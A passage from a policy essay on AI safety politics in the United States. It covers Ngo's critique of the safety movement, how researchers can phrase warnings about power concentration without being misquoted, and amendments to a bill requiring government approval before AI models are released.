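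Favoring audits also makes researchers' arguments harder for opponents of safety laws to borrow, because someone who campaigns for audits is hard to quote against them. The advice on language may not help with this. Opponents already use the phrase "power concentration", so a calm sentence about it fits easily into their material. A company's lobbyist would find it much harder to use a sentence about a chief executive who trains a model to be secretly loyal to him. Researchers may therefore have to choose between alarming people and being easy to misquote.

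### Ngo on why the safety movement provokes opposition

Richard Ngo, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, argued in 2024 that the safety movement creates some of its own opposition. He calls the movement "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, favors people who worry about AI when hiring and awarding grants, recruits students, and tries to keep some research and model weights private. Ngo accepts that nobody can achieve anything without some of this, but he thinks the safety movement does more of it than most advocacy groups because its members judge actions by their results, feel unusual urgency and focus on elites.

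Outsiders can't check the safety movement's motives, so they look at who would gain power. Ngo thinks this habit is useful, since people often invent arguments for what benefits them. He believes it explains much of the hostility to the movement, including criticism of developers that withhold their models, suspicion of billionaire donors, and the rise of accelerationists devoted to open-source AI.

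Sacks's posts of August 2026 fit this account well. 高 (2026) reports in *分散还是集中？* that Sacks complained about the hiring of Biden officials, Anthropic's large government affairs department, and its network of like-minded organizations promoting its preferred rules. Much of this could appear on Ngo's list.

Ngo has little evidence that the movement caused organized opposition. When a reader asked for some, he said he had nothing solid, only impressions from knowing people on both sides. He mentioned accelerationist flags that adapt the slogan "come and take it" to AI chips, and he read the flags as a direct response to proposals for controlling AI. He had also talked to several principled libertarians who moved toward the accelerationists because both groups opposed SB 1047.

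One reader replied that the opposition would have appeared anyway, because people who want AI to advance as fast as possible will fight rules that slow it and would have organized against whichever serious proposal came first. Ngo answered that Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for innovation could have gone into some other cause if AI safety had not been such a convenient enemy. Another reader thought he was wrong to picture open-source developers as small groups of hackers, since Meta was the largest supplier of open models. A third liked his practical advice but didn't think he had shown that the movement seeks power.

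The lobbying record partly supports both sides. a16z had money at stake and was already arguing against AI safety rules in 2023, before SB 1047 existed, so it needed little provocation. The libertarians Ngo met fit his point better if they had no such investments. His theory may better explain who joined the campaign than who paid for it.

Ngo advises safety advocates to write proposals that deliberately leave out perhaps 20% of the situations they worry about, because covering the last 20% causes far more resistance than covering the rest. Advocates who mainly fear large companies and governments should therefore leave open-source developers alone. He also wants advocates to stop thinking that they must "ensure" a good outcome, because people who think this way are tempted to control everyone who might spoil it.

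This makes political sense, but the danger may lie in the 20%. Ngo pictured open-source developers as a hacker collective unlikely to beat the big companies. By 2026 the leading open models came from well-funded companies and were only months behind the best closed ones, so exempting them leaves a larger gap than he assumed.

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, also blames some people worried about AI for a backlash, but for a different reason. He says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, used language that recalled religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence. If he is right, calmer language and better evidence would help a good deal, though on Ngo's account even a calm and well-supported proposal will meet resistance when it gives more power to the people who wrote it.

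### Keeping the two positions distinct

Advice on how researchers should word warnings about safety rules is mostly inference, because neither 80,000 Hours nor Ngo was writing about quotations in a lobbying campaign. But several writers offer good models.

The simplest habit is to judge specific provisions rather than regulation as a whole. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but says its sweeping preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good as written. An opponent could quote only the second judgment, but anyone who checked the source would see that Bullock, a lawyer, wanted to keep the bill and remove one part.

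It also helps to say what is becoming concentrated. "AI rules concentrate power" could refer to sales, the best models, chips or political authority. A more specific claim, such as "This clause lets one official decide who may use the best hacking model", is harder for a lobbyist to use against a law that requires companies to publish safety plans.

A warning about concentrated power will appeal to companies or to officials who want more authority if it names only the other side. In September 2026, 20 organizations signed a letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) demanding that the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. The letter discusses at length why nobody should trust the companies, but not how officials might abuse the standards. A signatory worried about both companies and officials could agree with every demand and add that the standards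 must bind a president's favorite company as firmly as its rivals.

Leicht shows how to combine a warning about government power with support for regulation. He thinks the American government is taking control of AI through informal pressure and secret guidance. In the same essay, he recommends passing the FRONTIER Act, protecting whistleblowers and giving outside evaluators more authority. He expects legislation to restrain officials who now act without it. Although his warning sounds like an argument for less regulation, someone who quoted it against all AI laws would have to ignore most of his remedies.

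Opponents of safety rules can easily cite a researcher's support for open models if that support is unconditional. She can instead say when she would support publishing a model's weights. For example, she might support it only if evaluators remove the model's safeguards, test whether it helps with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and find that it adds little to what people can already do with existing open models. She can then consistently defend the release of a model that passes and oppose the release of one that fails. Leicht similarly advises supporters of open source to develop tests that could show whether a model's dangerous abilities are really gone.

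A researcher can work with an ally on one measure without adopting the ally's whole program. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises that bill for licensing independent organizations to assess developers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Someone who wants binding government standards could campaign for independent assessment with the foundation while arguing with it about the standards. Writing down which measure the alliance covers is safer, because allies' positions change. CSIS recalls that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models and, about a year later, opposed SB 1047, which did not require a license.

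Researchers can apply the same test to opponents of safety rules. According to 高, Sacks says that critics of Anthropic never opposed all regulation, only rules that an industry uses to keep out competitors. The natural reply is to ask which safety rule he would support.

### A bill that requires approval before release

The two kinds of objection are easiest to confuse when a bill requires government approval. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed such a bill in 2025, which would bar developers from deploying an advanced model commercially until it met safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Schiff's MONITOR Act of December 2026 would also require approval. A simple version of such a bill would bar companies from releasing a frontier model until an agency in the Commerce Department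 had approved it.

An opponent like Sacks would repeat the objections to any permission system: approval delays would hurt startups most, open models would struggle to pass, and China would not wait. The opponent would conclude that Congress should reject the bill.

Someone who fears concentrated power would object that the agency could delay a company that had annoyed the president and hurry through one that had helped him. It could do this without refusing anyone, because a few extra questions could hold a company up for months. Congress should keep the tests and restrict what officials can do with them.

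The objections overlap on delay, but one ends in rejection and the other in amendments. At least four amendments would help.

The first is to publish the criteria. If everyone knows what a model must pass, a company can show that the agency treated it differently from a rival. The test questions could stay secret so that developers can't train for them. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a suitable procedure called notice and comment, in which an agency publishes draft rules and takes public comments before finishing them. The Act would give officials 180 days for each of three sets of rules, including the requirements for developers' safety frameworks and the licensing of evaluators. Published criteria will achieve less if the government classifies its decisions about which models count as frontier models, as Leicht says it plans to do.

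Deadlines limit how long officials can delay a model by asking extra questions. Leicht expects that officials who see models first will be tempted to slow down their tests or return a call on Monday instead of Friday. A bill could give the agency 45 days, but it must also specify what happens if the agency misses that deadline. If the model is then approved automatically, an understaffed agency will let dangerous models through. Similarly, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that one proposed framework's release requirement would have real force only if the testing agency could keep pace with every frontier release. If the model is instead refused automatically, officials can block it by doing nothing. A better rule might require the agency to ask a judge for a short extension and explain why it needs one.

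Court review lets a company challenge a refusal before a judge who doesn't work for the agency. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes a different use of courts in the bill by Obernolte and Trahan, under which an attorney general could go to court if an evaluator found a model too dangerous to release. Under that bill, the government has to act to stop a release. Under an approval bill, the model is already on hold, so an appeal need not endanger anyone as long as the hold lasts until the judge rules. The judge would have to rule quickly, though, because a model cleared after a year of appeal may no longer be worth releasing.

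Using several evaluators makes it harder to corrupt the result, but the voting rule matters as much as the number of evaluators. Suppose each evaluator independently has a 10% chance of failing a safe model and a 10% chance of passing a dangerous one.

| Rule for approval | Chance of blocking a safe model | Chance of releasing a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator decides | 10% | 10% |
| All three must approve | 27.1% | 0.1% |
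| Any one of three may approve | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring all three evaluators to approve protects best against catastrophe, but it gives each one a veto that a politician or competitor might want to influence. If approval from any one is enough, developers will be tempted to look for the most lenient. A majority rule reduces both problems. It helps less if the evaluators use the same tests or depend on the same customers, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five frontier labs, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. Congress could include one government evaluator and two private ones.

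Even with these amendments, the company and perhaps the government would have the model while the public waits for a decision. A bill meant to control dangerous AI could therefore give a few people temporary exclusive access to it. Researchers who worry about coups would want the agency to record how anyone uses the model during the review and to show those records to legislators from both parties.

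The amendments would answer only some of Sacks's objections. A deadline would shorten the wait for approval, and he would find it harder to argue that the bill lets officials decide however they like. But China would still face no such wait, and open models would still struggle to get approved, so he could reasonably continue to oppose the bill.

Without such a bill, developers may still need government approval in practice. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If so, someone who fears government power should compare the bill with the current practice, in which officials delay models informally, under no published rules. An approval law with good safeguards could leave those officials with less discretion than they have now.

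### What can go wrong in practice

Legislators and journalists sometimes miss qualifications, so if a researcher supports an approval bill "if amended", its supporters may count her as an opponent and its opponents may quote her as one. She can reduce this risk by stating her support for the bill's purpose and her objection to its wording in the same sentence, and by publishing the exact text of her amendments. If the bill reaches a final vote without those amendments, she still has to decide whether to support it. It would be more honest to decide beforehand which amendments are essential to her support.

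Amendments can also weaken a bill. The Carnegie Endowment described a shift from liability to transparency after SB 1047. That shift was an important loss for those who wanted developers to pay for catastrophes, but the strong rule it gave up never took effect, and the weaker rules that replaced it are now law in three states.

Safety researchers don't always have to compromise to get a law, and holding out can lead to better bills. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting by frontier developers, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains. Bullock and others criticized federal preemption, and by December none of the three main federal bills would override stronger state laws. Their criticism may not have caused the change, since public opinion and a summer of AI incidents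 were also pushing Congress toward stricter rules.

Which measures survive also depends on whom safety advocates choose as allies. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, recommend an alliance between "doomers", who fear catastrophe, and "ethicists", who focus on present harms such as surveillance and poor working conditions. They argue that the feud between the two helps technology lobbyists. Both groups could support more technical expertise in government, better ways to measure AI's risks, third-party audits, a public system for tracking incidents, disclosure by developers, and clear liability for harm. To get good audits, Arnold and Toner suggest that the government could buy certain AI systems only if an outside auditor had certified them, and that a public board could oversee the auditors, as one already does for auditors of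 public companies.

*We are fighting a shared battle* proposes an even broader alliance, based on the view that all the main harms of AI come from the concentration of power in and through it. This view would give every group the same opponent, but it would also make safety advocates sound more like a16z. It also doesn't fit every danger well, since there is no concentrated power to break up when a terrorist uses an open model to make a pathogen.

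Leicht would have safety advocates look for partners among accelerationists. He thinks both groups should distrust centralized control by the security services, safety advocates because officials might sacrifice safety for short-term politics and accelerationists because officials undervalue the benefits of AI. The two groups could agree on outside evaluators, whistleblower protection and a larger role for civilian agencies. They would find it harder to agree on liability, which Arnold and Toner want and a16z's Midha would eliminate for model developers.

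The September letter to the Senate looks much like the alliance Arnold and Toner describe. Its signatories include the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, which agree on little else. They left out liability and limited themselves to three main demands: binding government standards, mandatory independent evaluations, and a federal minimum that states may exceed.

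Working with AI companies can still be useful. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomed the largest companies' calls for regulation and singled out the proposal to place independent monitors inside them, which Amodei and Altman had just endorsed. Schiff wanted a law to require monitors at every company. In its letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation likewise calls the companies' voluntary transparency a step forward, but warns that the companies decide how far it extends. A researcher who accepts a desk at Anthropic can therefore learn things that help Congress write a better law, but she should also say publicly what the company wouldn't let her see.

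The possible allies also disagree about timing. Before the midterm elections, Leicht argued for passing some minimal legislation soon, even if waiting might produce a better bill, because the executive would keep gaining power in the meantime. The bills got stronger while Congress waited, but none of them is law, and the administration still has its informal control over releases.
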